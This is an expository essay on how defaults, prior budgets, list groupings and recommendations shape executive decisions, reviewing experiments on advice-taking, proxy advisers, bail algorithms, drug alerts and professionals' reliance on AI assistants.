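*The Limits of Defaults* (White, Jiang and Albarracín, 2021) found that defaults had a larger effect on people who had to decide quickly. It combined its main experiments with several pilots, for a total of 2,359 participants, who could give a ten-cent bonus to charity. Some had two seconds to decide, and the rest had longer or no limit. With two seconds, 78 percent donated when donating was the default and 33 percent when it wasn't. With more time, the figures were 61 and 51 percent.

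Two seconds is barely enough to read a line and click, so part of that gap probably comes from people who ran out of time. The last experiment supports this, because the default shifted donations by 65 points among people who didn't know about the two-second limit, compared with 46 points among those who did. White and colleagues suggest that those who knew felt manipulated and resisted. A simpler explanation is that those who didn't know may have still been thinking when the page moved on.

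Decision time seems to matter less over longer periods. White and colleagues mention two earlier studies that found no link between decision time and the strength of the default. People took about twenty seconds to a minute in one study and almost five minutes in the other. An executive with ten minutes for a memo is closer to these people than to someone with two seconds. But if forty items arrive on Thursday with objections due on Friday, some may get no attention, and the default then takes effect without having persuaded anyone.

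### From consumers and citizens to executives

Most of the people in these experiments were choosing products, medical care, donations or energy plans for themselves. Management was not among the fields that Jachimowicz and colleagues compared. They found that defaults had larger effects on consumer choices than on environmental ones. In Behavioral Scientist's *Defaults Are Not the Same by Default*, members of the same team suggest that this is because people hold stronger and more varied views about the environment than about things like which search engine to use. If that is right, a default should have little effect on an executive's choice between two $60 million plans and more on the renewal of an insurance policy. But nobody tested this explanation directly, and an executive may well have no firm view on a large but technical proposal.

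Trust is likely to matter in companies too. Jachimowicz and colleagues cite an experiment in which defaults had less influence on people who distrusted whoever had set them. White and colleagues list a study in which defaults backfired among skeptical shoppers. They also list one on HPV vaccination in which 52 percent of parents accepted the vaccine for their sons when it was the default and 75 percent did when it wasn't. An executive who has often caught a division padding its requests may scrutinize a plan more closely because that division made it the default.

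Defaults could also be stronger in companies than in the experiments. An executive who blocks a plan may embarrass the colleague who prepared it, a risk that a consumer unchecking a box doesn't face. Responsibility is also easier to spread. If six people are told that "Plan A proceeds unless you object", each may assume that one of the others has read the plan closely. These are reasons to expect an effect, but they don't show how large it would be.

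Defaults take several forms at the approval step:

- **Proceeding unless someone objects.** Silence counts as consent, so a plan can go ahead because the executive agreed, forgot or was on vacation.
- **Pre-filled resolutions.** A draft reading "The board approves Plan A" isn't a default if the plan stops when nobody signs. It still makes approval easier than writing an alternative, and suggests that somebody expects a yes. It becomes a default on a consent agenda, where a board passes a list of routine items in one vote unless a director asks to discuss one.
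- **Automatic renewals.** A contract may continue for another year unless the firm gives notice 90 days before it ends. The date for deciding then passes long before anyone is thinking about the contract.
- **Last year's budget.** This is a default only if it carries over when the firm fails to agree on a new one. Usually it is just the first column of the spreadsheet, and managers have to explain any departure from it.

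Delegation can work much like a default, because a division's plan takes effect unless someone at headquarters steps in. Hoang, Gatzer and Ruckes (2024), in *The Economics of Capital Allocation in Firms*, surveyed 115 chief financial officers in Western Europe in 2010. On average, about 40 percent of their firms' capital spending needed no explicit approval from headquarters. Firms have good reasons to delegate, since a division often knows more about its own machines than headquarters does, and reviewing every purchase would be slow.

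### How closely budgets follow last year's

*How to put your money where your strategy is* (Hall, Lovallo and Musters, 2012), an article for the consultancy McKinsey, examined capital spending from 1990 to 2005 at more than 1,600 US companies with several lines of business. It measured the correlation between each year's distribution of capital across business units and the previous year's. The average was 0.92, where 1 would mean no change in the pattern. For a third of the businesses it was 0.99.

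Some of the stability that Hall and colleagues found reflects only size, because big businesses need more capital than small ones every year. Suppose a firm gives its three units $100 million, $50 million and $10 million one year, then $90 million, $50 million and $20 million the next. The smallest unit's budget has doubled, yet an ordinary correlation between the two years is above 0.999, because the largest unit still gets far more than the smallest. A correlation of 0.92 therefore doesn't mean that 92 percent of the money goes to the same units as the year before.

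More telling evidence comes from a business game they ran with several groups of senior executives. The players divided a capital budget among the businesses of an invented company, using the same forecasts of growth and returns. Half also saw how the company had divided its capital the year before. These players stayed much closer to the old allocation, although it had little to do with future returns, while the others followed the forecasts.

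Hall and colleagues attribute the result to anchoring, the tendency of a number to pull later judgments toward it even when it is irrelevant. They add that loss aversion makes managers reluctant to give up resources. The game had no default, since players had to submit an allocation either way. Seeing last year's numbers seems to have been enough to influence them. But the article doesn't give the number of players or the size of the difference, and some players may have assumed that the previous managers knew something that wasn't in the forecasts.

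### Equal splits across whatever the memo lists

People often divide money evenly when there is no obvious starting figure. Fox, Bardolet and Lieb (2005) review evidence of this habit in *Partition Dependence in Decision Analysis, Resource Allocation, and Consumer Choice*, a chapter of Zwick and Rapoport's *Experimental Business Research*. For instance, Samuelson and Zeckhauser found that about half of a large group of university employees split their retirement money equally between stocks and bonds.

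How much a business gets from an even split depends on which items are listed separately, and the drafter makes the list. Suppose a firm has $120 million to invest in a software business and a hardware business, and hardware has separate units in America, Europe and Asia. A careful analysis of returns would give software 30 percent, or $36 million. The table shows what software receives if the executive divides the money evenly, and if the executive settles halfway between that amount and $36 million.

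| Units listed in the memo | Even split | Analysis | Halfway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software; hardware | $60 million | $36 million | $48 million |
| Software; hardware America; hardware Europe; hardware Asia | $30 million | $36 million | $33 million |

In the halfway case, regrouping the hardware units changes software's allocation by $15 million, even though the firm's businesses and their prospects are the same in both rows. An executive who leans toward even splits gives software too much with one list and too little with the other.

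Fox and colleagues call this partition dependence, and they describe an early experiment by Bardolet, Fox and Lovallo that worked almost exactly this way. Executive MBA students allocated the capital budget of a fictional company. Its Home Care division operated in three regions, Beauty Care in two and Health Care only in the United States. One group divided the money among the three divisions, and the other among the six regional units. Both groups had the same description of the company, and Health Care was a single item on both lists. The median student gave it 33 percent when it was one of three items and 20 percent when it was one of six. An even split would have given it 33 and 17 percent.

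*Corporate Capital Allocation* (Bardolet, Fox and Lovallo, 2011) reports two experiments with experienced managers, whose allocations also varied with how the invented firm was organized. In the company records it analyzes, firms' actual capital allocations leaned toward equal amounts for each business unit. The records alone couldn't show why, but the experiments suggest that the list of units is part of the reason.

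The way a list divides its categories can influence forecasts and the weighting of criteria as well as budgets. Fox and colleagues describe a study in which MBA students estimated where two stock indexes would end the year. When "4,000 or below" was a single range, the median estimate of its probability was 25 percent for the unfamiliar Jakarta index. When that range was split into three, the probabilities added up to 75 percent. For the more familiar NASDAQ, the figures were 25 and 50 percent, so knowledge reduced the effect but did not remove it. In another study, business students evaluating jobs gave "job security" a weight of 0.30. When researchers split it into the stability of the firm and the security of the post, the two parts received a combined weight of 0.44. A drafter who splits "risk" into four criteria and leaves "growth" as one may therefore make a cautious plan look better.

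As with gain and loss wording, one could defend the managers by arguing that the list carries information. A company that presents health care as one of three divisions may be indicating that it matters as much as the other two. That could justify some adjustment, but the students could see the figures for every unit. The argument is also weak when the drafter chose the grouping for convenience or to help a favored division.

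Last year's budget and the equal split favor different allocations whenever last year's shares were unequal. The McKinsey game varied whether players saw the old budget, and the experiment with the health unit varied the list, so neither shows which influence is stronger when both are present. Presumably, old figures dominate in an established annual budget, while the list matters more for a new fund or after a reorganization, when no one can look up what each unit received before.

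### Costs, politics and good reasons to persist

Stable budgets don't prove that executives are biased, because changing course can be expensive, as when a factory is half built. Hall and colleagues acknowledge that companies in capital-intensive industries often commit money more than five years ahead. Such costs explain stable advertising budgets less convincingly, since a company can usually move advertising money from one brand to another within months. At one consumer goods company with 40 brands, average spending over the previous five years accounted for 87 percent of the variation in advertising budgets for 2010. But big brands tend to stay big, so this figure has the same weakness as the correlation for capital.

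Politics is another plausible cause. A division head who receives less than last year looks weak, and will fight a cut even when it would benefit the company. One chief executive told Hall and colleagues, "If you're asking me to play Robin Hood, that's not going to work." Politics may also encourage even splits, since equal shares are easy to defend to competing managers. Fox and colleagues cite David Scharfstein's study of 165 conglomerates, which found that the companies tended to invest too little in strong divisions and too much in weak ones. The tendency was smaller where managers owned more of the company. That suggests incentives matter, although Fox and colleagues think managers with more at stake may also think harder and rely less on a simple rule.

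The finance chiefs surveyed by Hoang and colleagues often knew they were evening out budgets. Forty-seven percent said they at least sometimes spread money more evenly than financial criteria would suggest. Yet 84 percent said they at least sometimes moved money from divisions with plenty of cash to divisions with better opportunities, and those who did this were more likely to even out budgets as well (52 percent, compared with 22 percent of the others). The reason that stood out was communication. A division's staff, and sometimes investors, take a cut as a sign that headquarters has lost faith in the division, so a firm may fund a weak division to avoid giving that impression. Respondents could only report motives they knew about and were willing to admit, and only 12 percent of the firms contacted took part, but an intentional policy of this kind is still hard to describe as an error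 of judgment.

Persistence can also be justified when a market's prospects change slowly, because last year's allocation is then a sensible first guess and starting from zero every year would waste time. Hall and colleagues argue that most firms persist far too much. Over the 15 years, the third of companies that moved the most capital between businesses returned an average of 10.2 percent a year to shareholders, compared with 7.8 percent for the third that moved the least. But companies with attractive new opportunities have both a reason to move capital and a good chance of high returns, so the difference doesn't show that moving capital caused the higher returns. Over periods of less than three years, the companies that moved more capital did worse. McKinsey also sells strategy advice, so it has an interest in concluding that firms should change more.

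The experiments remove the other explanations. An invented company has no half-built factories and no division heads to offend, yet last year's numbers and the list of units still influenced how executives and managers divided its money. The same influences probably operate in real budgets, but the experiments don't show how much of the observed stability they cause. The case for bias is strongest where money could be moved cheaply and nobody would lose face, such as an unchanged advertising split between two brands that report to the same manager.

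## How much weight a recommendation gets

A recommendation makes explicit the advice that people may infer from a default. Researchers know a good deal about how far people follow advice in general, but much less about how much of that influence comes from the recommendation itself rather than the reasons given with it.

### Measuring the pull of advice

Most experiments on advice use numbers. A person makes a first estimate, reads an adviser's estimate and then gives a final one. The weight on advice is

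(final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose an executive expects a reorganization to save $40 million. The memo puts the savings at $60 million, and the executive settles on $48 million. The memo's weight is (48 − 40) / (60 − 40) = 0.4. A weight of 0 means the executive ignored the memo's figure, and 1 means the executive adopted it. If the executive had reacted to the memo by dropping to $36 million, the weight would be −0.2, but such cases are rare, perhaps less than 5 percent, according to a review cited in *Advice taking when the stakes are high* (2025).

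An average weight can hide very different behavior. If 100 executives average 0.4, they may all have moved two-fifths of the way to the memo's figure, or 40 may have adopted it while 60 ignored it. In the second case, a badly wrong memo would mislead 40 people. The measure also becomes erratic when the first estimate is close to the advice. If the memo's figure is $60 million, an executive who moves from $59 million to $58 million gets a weight of −1 for a trivial change.

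Weight on advice doesn't work for approvals, because there is no point 40 percent of the way from "reject" to "approve". For choices like these, some researchers use the "switch fraction", which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) defines as how often people change their initial answer to adopt the AI's advice. This measure would miss the influence of a recommendation that kept an executive from having second thoughts about a plan they already favored.

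Both measures also require an initial answer, but executives often read the memo before they have one. A researcher could ask for an estimate in advance, but people who have committed to a figure may then defend it. The researcher can instead compare groups. If executives who never see the memo's $60 million estimate give an average of $40 million, and those who see it give an average of $52 million, the memo moved the group's average by $12 million of the $20 million distance, or 0.6. For yes-or-no decisions, the researcher can compare approval rates.

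### Why people discount advice

People usually stay closer to their own estimate than to the adviser's. *Advice taking when the stakes are high* cites a 2006 review that put the typical weight on advice at 0.2 to 0.3, and a 2023 meta-analysis that found an average of 0.39. The meta-analysis covered 129 datasets from about 17,300 participants and found signs of publication bias, so the true average may be lower.

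Researchers often treat 0.5 as the sensible weight, because the average of two equally good, independent estimates is usually more accurate than either one. More generally, if the executive's estimates are typically off by E and the drafter's by D, and the errors are unrelated and equally likely to be too high or too low, the best weight for the drafter's estimate is E² / (E² + D²). The table shows the results for an executive who is typically off by $20 million.

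| Drafter's typical error | Best weight | Error at the best weight | Error at a weight of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 0.8 | $8.9 million | $12.6 million |
| $20 million | 0.5 | $14.1 million | $14.4 million |
| $40 million | 0.2 | $17.9 million | $20.0 million |

When the drafter is as accurate as the executive, a weight of 0.4 instead of 0.5 makes the executive's estimate only slightly less accurate. The loss is much larger when the drafter is twice as accurate. When the drafter is half as accurate, a weight of 0.4 leaves the executive no better off than ignoring the memo. Whether executives follow advice too much or too little therefore depends mostly on how good the advice is. The formula also assumes an honest drafter, but one who wants the plan approved may overstate the savings every time.

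The usual explanation for discounting advice is that people know all the reasons for their own estimate but few of the adviser's. In *Receiving other people's advice*, participants gave their own opinion more weight than the adviser's, and the more knowledgeable ones discounted advice more, which can be sensible because they have less to learn from it. But Yaniv (2012) found that simply having an opinion can make people use advice less well. In three studies, some "blindfolded" participants combined other people's estimates but couldn't form their own. They weighed those estimates evenly and were more accurate than participants who had an opinion and stuck to it, although they felt less confident.

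An executive who opens a memo with no prior view is blindfolded in this sense, but usually reads only one opinion. The executive then has no other opinions to average with it, and so adopts the drafter's errors.

The adviser's reputation also matters, though less than one might hope. In the meta-analysis, people gave advice a weight of 0.48 when the adviser was described as good, 0.37 when the description was neutral and 0.32 when the adviser was described as poor. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant. When people knew nothing about the adviser's quality, they gave advice a weight of 0.55 on uncertain or subjective questions, such as stock forecasts, and 0.35 on questions with a definite answer. Most figures in a strategy memo are forecasts, so executives may give them more weight than the overall average of 0.39.

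### From algorithm aversion to "cognitive surrender"

In 2015, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey described algorithm aversion, in which people use an algorithm less after seeing it make a mistake. In 2019, Logg, Minson and Moore described algorithm appreciation, in which people doing structured tasks often prefer an algorithm's judgment to a person's. The two findings are compatible, because someone may trust an algorithm until it fails. Aversion seems fairly easy to reduce. According to NIM, people accept algorithms more often when they can modify the output, and aversion declines as they become familiar with the technology or learn that others use it successfully.

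Those studies mostly predate chatbots that explain their answers in fluent prose. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) tested such a chatbot in three experiments with 1,372 participants. They coined the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny. Participants worked on seven puzzles that each had a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer 10 cents, but the ball costs 5.

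In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could ask an assistant based on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Shaw and Nave secretly instructed the assistant to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong one to others, each with a short explanation. People consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 93 percent of its right answers and 80 percent of its wrong ones.

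The 80 percent overstates the assistant's influence, because its wrong answers were the ones people tend to reach on their own. Without the assistant, people solved 45.8 percent of the puzzles. With it, they solved 71.0 percent when its answer was right and 31.5 percent when it was wrong. Wrong advice lowered accuracy by 14.3 percentage points on average, including the puzzles on which people didn't consult the assistant. If the assistant's presence made no difference to those, wrong advice lowered accuracy by about 27 points on the puzzles where people consulted the assistant (14.3 / 0.528). By the same reasoning, right advice raised accuracy by about 46 points.

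People with access to the assistant were also more confident in their answers than those without it (77 percent, compared with 65), although about half of the assistant's answers were wrong. Those who got more wrong answers from it were not clearly less confident. An executive's confidence after consulting an AI may therefore be a poor indicator of the quality of the advice.

The third experiment tested a remedy. Some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had got it right. They rejected 42 percent of the assistant's wrong answers, compared with 20 percent in the control group, and followed 92 percent of its right answers, compared with 88 percent. They became better at telling good answers from bad, whereas algorithm aversion would have made them distrust the assistant in general. But they still accepted more than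 half of the wrong answers. Because they received the money and feedback together, it's unclear which one helped, and an executive who approves a three-year plan gets no comparable feedback.

The effect of time pressure was less clear. With 30 seconds per puzzle, people who consulted the assistant followed 72 percent of its wrong answers, about the same as the 75 percent without a time limit. In the pooled data from all three experiments, however, time pressure made people less likely to reject a wrong answer and then find the right one.

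The participants were laboratory and online volunteers solving trick questions, whose answers they could check in a minute. An executive can't check a forecast of next year's margin that way, which could make deference stronger. But an executive may also know the business well, which could make it weaker, and the volunteers had no comparable knowledge to draw on. Participants who trusted AI more followed its wrong answers more often, while those who scored higher on a short intelligence test followed them less often.

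AI advice can also discourage people from admitting that they don't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found this even when the advice was wrong and people had an incentive to be accurate. For an executive deciding whether to approve a memo, the equivalent is sending it back with questions, which is often the right response to a weak proposal.

People don't defer to AI on everything, though. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants discussed a donation with a language model or another person, or got no advice. They preferred the AI's advice, but donations did not differ between the groups. Participants also rated advisers who agreed with them as less manipulative. A donation depends on what people care about, but they may believe an AI knows the answer to a puzzle better than they do. The choice between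 the safe Plan A and the risky Plan B depends on both the forecasts and how much risk the executive thinks the firm should take.

Gain and loss wording may affect trust in an AI as well as attitudes to risk. Gurney, Miller and Pynadath (2023), in *The Role of Heuristics and Biases During Complex Choices*, had 400 online participants search for the best combination of two dial settings, first alone and then with an AI controlling one dial. Some tried to gain points and others to limit their losses. Some participants, particularly in the loss group, relied too much on the AI and got worse results. The AI was a simple search program that gave no arguments, so this is only a hint that a loss-worded memo could make executives defer more to an AI.

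### Managers who consulted an AI

Few experiments have tested managers. In *Managerial overreliance on AI-augmented decision-making processes*, Keding and Meissner (2021) gave 150 senior participants written scenarios about investing in research and development. The advice was identical but attributed to either an AI or a human, which isolates the effect of the source. They argue that AI advice changes managers' choices, distorts how they see the outcomes and can lead them to rely on it too much. But even if managers are more willing to follow the same advice when it is attributed to an AI, that doesn't prove overreliance, because they might have trusted the human adviser too little. Proving it would also require knowing how good each kind of adviser usually is.

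Managers also want people to have the majority say in decisions that involve machines. In *Human-Machine Collaboration in Managerial Decision Making* (2021), Haesevoets and colleagues asked managers how they would divide that say. Managers were willing to involve machines, and their acceptance rose with the human share up to about 70 percent, then leveled off. These were stated preferences and may not predict behavior. An executive who keeps all the formal authority but approves nearly every AI recommendation has given the machine much more than a 30 percent say.

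In *Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions* (Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders, 2025), nearly 300 managers and executives forecast Nvidia's share price, then consulted either ChatGPT or their peers and forecast again. Those who used ChatGPT became more optimistic and overconfident, and their forecasts got worse, while those who talked to peers became more conservative and their forecasts improved.

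The change in optimism is more convincing than the change in accuracy, because everyone forecast the same share and a single price determined which group did better. If Nvidia had soared, the optimists would have been more accurate, and the same experiment might have been used to argue for ChatGPT. Parra-Moyano and colleagues suggest several reasons for the optimism, including the AI's reliance on past trends, its air of authority and its lack of emotional caution. They also point out that discussion among peers has its own social dynamics. But ChatGPT and the peers gave different advice, so the experiment can't show whether managers would have responded the same way to a colleague who made ChatGPT's arguments.

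### Separating the label from the reasons

None of these experiments isolates the word "recommended". Shaw and Nave's assistant gave an explanation with each answer, and Keding and Meissner varied who gave the advice. To isolate the label, an experimenter would need four versions of the $60 million memo:

| | No label | Plan A labeled "recommended" |
|---|---|---|
| **No reasons for Plan A** | Version 1 | Version 2 |
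| **A page of reasons for Plan A** | Version 3 | Version 4 |

The difference between versions 1 and 2 gives the effect of the label alone, and the difference between 3 and 4 gives its effect when reasons accompany it. The second comparison is closer to a real memo. The label might add little there, because a page of reasons for Plan A already shows what the drafter prefers, or it might add a lot, because a busy executive can read the label and skip the page.

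### Voting recommendations to shareholders

The best evidence on recommendations in real corporate decisions comes from shareholder votes. Proxy advisers are firms that recommend how investors should vote their shares on matters such as mergers, directors and executive pay. The largest, Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS), covered almost 40,000 meetings a year for more than 1,600 institutional clients when Malenko and Shen studied it. A fund manager with thousands of votes to cast has little time for each one, much like an executive with ten minutes to read a memo.

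Larcker and Tayan (2024) cite data showing that when ISS recommends a vote against, shareholder support is 17 points lower for plans to pay staff in shares and 18 points lower for directors running unopposed. But shareholders may dislike the same bad proposals that ISS does. To find the effect of the recommendation itself, one needs to compare similar companies that got different recommendations for a reason unrelated to the merits of what was being voted on.

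Malenko and Shen (2018) found such a reason in ISS's rules, as they explained in a letter to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. They studied "say-on-pay" votes from 2010 and 2011, in which shareholders approved or rejected executives' pay. ISS first checked whether a company's one-year and three-year returns to shareholders were below the median for its industry. If both were, ISS examined the company's pay in depth and was more likely to recommend a vote against it. Companies just above and just below the median are nearly alike, since a small change in share prices could have put either on the other side.

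The chance of a negative recommendation was about 10 percent just above the cutoff and 25 percent just below it, so the rule changed the recommendation for about 15 in every 100 companies near the cutoff. Support fell by about 3.75 percentage points at the cutoff. Malenko and Shen divided this drop by the 15-point difference and found that a negative recommendation reduced support by 25 percentage points. This division magnifies any error in measuring the drop, but several checks support the result. Support did not change sharply at the cutoff in 2012, after ISS had dropped the rule, or in votes on directors, to which the rule did not apply.

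A 25-point drop would usually leave a popular pay plan with a majority, since a plan with 90 percent support would still get 65 percent. But investors regard opposition above 20 percent as a sign of serious discontent, and companies often change their pay practices in response.

This effect comes from a negative recommendation together with the report behind it. ISS was more likely to give companies below the cutoff a "vote against" label, and it also examined them more closely, which may have uncovered real faults. The report's argument may have persuaded investors who read about those faults. If so, their mistake might have been approving similar pay plans at companies just above the cutoff, which ISS had examined less closely.

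Other findings suggest that many investors relied on the recommendation itself. ISS had more influence at companies with many small or short-term institutional shareholders, who gain little from doing their own research. Larcker and Tayan also cite a study in which ISS's opposition was associated with a 51 percent difference in support among institutional investors but only a 2 percent difference among individual investors. If investors were reacting only to bad proposals, one might expect individuals to oppose them too, although they may follow pay disputes less closely.

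An older estimate is much lower. In *The Power of Proxy Advisors*, Choi, Fisch and Kahan adjusted for company factors that matter to investors and concluded that an ISS recommendation shifts 6 to 10 percent of votes. They studied director elections, where shareholders may follow ISS less than they do on pay, and adjusting for known factors is a weaker method than comparing companies just above and below a cutoff. They also attribute much of ISS's influence to its collecting information that its clients consider important, which would make following it reasonable.

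Recommendations can also change proposals before anyone votes. Larcker, McCall and Ormazabal (2013) found that many companies changed their pay plans ahead of the first compulsory say-on-pay votes in 2011 to suit ISS and its rivals. Share prices fell in response, which suggests investors thought the changes were harmful. The influence can also be beneficial. *Proxy Advisory Firms and Corporate Shareholder Engagement* found that companies talked to their shareholders more when weak support in a pay vote triggered an ISS review, and shareholders seemed to value it. A division within a firm could likewise tailor its plans to what it knows the drafter tends to recommend, and a study of approvals alone would miss that influence.

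The proxy advice industry has changed a great deal since 2011. In October 2025, Glass Lewis, ISS's main rival, announced it would stop offering a single standard set of voting recommendations in 2027. The US Justice Department has withdrawn a 1987 letter assuring ISS it would not face antitrust action, according to Law360's *DOJ Pulls ISS Letter, Signals Possible Antitrust Enforcement*. On December 2, 2026, the SEC issued guidance that investment advisers don't have to vote every share their clients hold, according to Almazora's *SEC says proxy voting is optional for advisers with passive clients* (2026). The next day, SEC chair Paul Atkins urged advisers to rely less on any single source of voting advice, according to EconoTimes' *SEC Chair Atkins Says Advisers Retain Responsibility for Proxy Votes* (2026).

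The SEC's guidance permits two alternatives that could affect ISS's influence very differently. In pass-through voting, a fund lets its own investors decide, and individual investors have shown little sign of following ISS. In mirror voting, a fund splits its votes in the same proportions as other shareholders. If a negative recommendation cuts those shareholders' support from 90 to 65 percent, the fund's votes also split 65 to 35, so the recommendation has the same effect on the result even though the fund never read it.

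## How often professionals accept or override recommendations

Measuring a recommendation's influence requires both the acceptance rate and an estimate of how people would have decided without the recommendation. If executives approve 92 percent of recommended plans but would have approved 80 percent anyway, the effect is 12 percentage points. Executives at another firm might override most recommendations and approve only 40 percent of recommended plans. If they would have approved 10 percent without the label, the effect is 30 points.

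### Estimating what people would have done anyway

Random assignment gives that estimate most directly. In Dane County, Wisconsin, a formula scores the risk that an arrested person will miss court or commit a new crime, then recommends either cash bail or release on a signature. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyzed a trial that showed a judge the scores and the recommendation only in randomly chosen cases. The researchers also knew what the formula recommended in the other cases.

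| | Recommendation hidden | Recommendation shown |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Judge's decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Judge required cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |

Seeing the formula's recommendation increased the judge's agreement with it by 5.6 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 4 points. Someone who saw only the right-hand column might wrongly conclude that the formula guided three-quarters of the decisions. The judge required cash bail about equally often with or without the recommendation, so it mainly changed which defendants had to pay.

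When an organization can't randomize, it may introduce a tool at some sites before others. Researchers can then compare sites that have the tool with sites still waiting for it, provided that both would otherwise have changed in the same way. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, used this approach to study a job test that 15 firms introduced at 131 locations. Researchers can also compare cases just above and just below a score cutoff, as they did with proxy advisers, but this measures the effect only for cases near the cutoff.

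### Adding a recommendation to a known forecast

The Dane County judge received the scores and the recommendation together, so the trial can't show which mattered. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, separated the two using a change in Kentucky law. Judges there could already learn whether a defendant's predicted risk was low, moderate or high. From June 2011, the law also recommended release without money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants, but made no recommendation for high-risk defendants. The method of calculating risk stayed the same.

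After the change, lenient decisions for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose by 50 percent compared with those for high-risk defendants. The law also made judges consider the risk levels, so part of this rise may have come from judges who had previously ignored them. After allowing for this, Albright estimated that the recommendation alone increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent in cases near the cutoff. These are relative increases. Judges had been lenient in 32 percent of all cases before the change, so a 35 percent increase would be about 11 percentage points. In misdemeanor cases with no risk factors, where the risk level added almost nothing to what a judge knew, lenient decisions rose by about 15 percentage points.

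This comes closer to isolating the effect of the word "recommended" than the advice experiments do, because the forecast stayed the same. Albright attributes the effect to judges expecting less blame for a mistake if they followed a recommendation. An executive who approves the plan consultants recommended is similarly protected from blame.

A label in a memo would probably have a smaller effect than the Kentucky law. A legislature has more authority over judges than a drafter has over an executive, and judges had to give a reason for overriding the recommendation, although a few words such as "flight risk" were enough. The law could also change many decisions, because it recommended leniency in about 90 percent of cases.

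### Drug alerts that doctors override

Hospital prescribing systems warn doctors about problems such as dangerous drug combinations, and doctors dismiss most of these warnings. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a review of 23 studies, found override rates between 46.2 and 96.2 percent. Expert raters considered between 29.4 and 100 percent of the overrides appropriate, depending partly on the type of alert. A high override rate may therefore mean that doctors are careless or that the system produces too many pointless warnings.

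Doctors who override an alert may still act on it. Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023), in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, found that doctors at a Saudi hospital overrode 92.2 percent of 7,098 alerts. For 33 percent of the overrides, the reason they gave was that they would monitor the patient as recommended, and for another 27.1 percent, that they would adjust the dose as recommended. If they did so, about 60 percent of the overrides followed the system's advice in some way. Some doctors may have picked whichever reason closed the window fastest. But *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* notes that doctors may override an alert and later stop one of the drugs or order a heart test.

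### When overriding helps

In Dane County, the judge was right to override the formula fairly often, because following it in every case would have led to more errors, especially by requiring cash bail from people who would have stayed out of trouble without it. But seeing the recommendations did not make the judge more accurate.

Judges in another US city did much worse. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, found that 90 percent of the judges studied performed worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most judges' overrides were no better than random. According to NBER's summary of the research, *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), judges rejected 12 percent of recommendations to release a defendant and 54 percent of recommendations to detain one. Misconduct among the people they released was 2.4 percentage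 points higher than it would have been if the algorithm had released the same number of people.

The judges who outperformed the algorithm paid attention to relevant facts that it didn't use, such as drug problems and whether a defendant could afford bail. The others were more easily swayed by irrelevant events. After hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, they released fewer of the unrelated defendants they saw afterward.

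Hoffman and colleagues found in their hiring study that, among managers with similar applicants to choose from, those who more often hired against the test's recommendations ended up with worse employees on average. Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues (2022), in *Decision Authority and the Returns to Algorithms*, studied a city inspections department. Two algorithms predicted better than the inspectors did, but the inspectors overrode the recommendations and their decisions did not improve.

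The best evidence for combining an algorithm with human discretion comes from child protection. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) describes a trial in which teams of social workers decided which of 4,681 reported families to investigate. For a random set of families, the teams could see a score from 1 to 20 that predicted the risk of a child's removal from home. They consulted it in at least 73 percent of those decisions. Hospital admissions for injuries were 21 percent lower among children in the families whose scores were available, although the teams investigated no more families overall.

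The social workers did not investigate high-scoring children more often than before. Their discussion notes suggest that the score instead drew their attention to information it left out, such as recent changes in a family. In simulations, the teams with the score did better than the algorithm would have done alone. Measuring only how often they followed the score would have missed most of this benefit.

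Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, ran a randomized evaluation of 4,752 child referrals. Supervisors who saw the scores ordered more services and foster-care placements for the highest-risk children, and later reports of maltreatment fell.

### Language-model tools in professional work

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested 46 dermatology physicians with an assistant that cited medical sources. The physicians answered each question alone, saw the assistant's answer and citations, and then gave a final answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

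Overall, the physicians adopted the assistant's correct answer in 64.3 percent of cases where they had been wrong, and kept their own correct answer in 64.6 percent of cases where the assistant was wrong. These rates differed greatly between answers whose citations seemed to support them and answers whose citations didn't.

| | A citation seemed to support the assistant | No citation seemed to support it |
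|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, assistant right: adopted the assistant's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Physician right, assistant wrong: kept own answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

The lower row is based on only 48 decisions. The physicians also judged whether each citation was supportive, so those who already found the assistant convincing may have rated its sources more generously. Still, they often gave up a correct answer after checking the sources, which suggests that footnotes may not be a reliable way to catch a bad recommendation.

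Professionals don't always use an AI's advice well. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarizes three randomized trials in which physicians worked with language models. Access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve diagnosis in the first trial. In the second, it improved decisions about patient care, but physicians took longer. In the third, from 2026, AI help improved diagnosis. Physicians with AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone in any of the trials, which suggests that they rejected some good advice.

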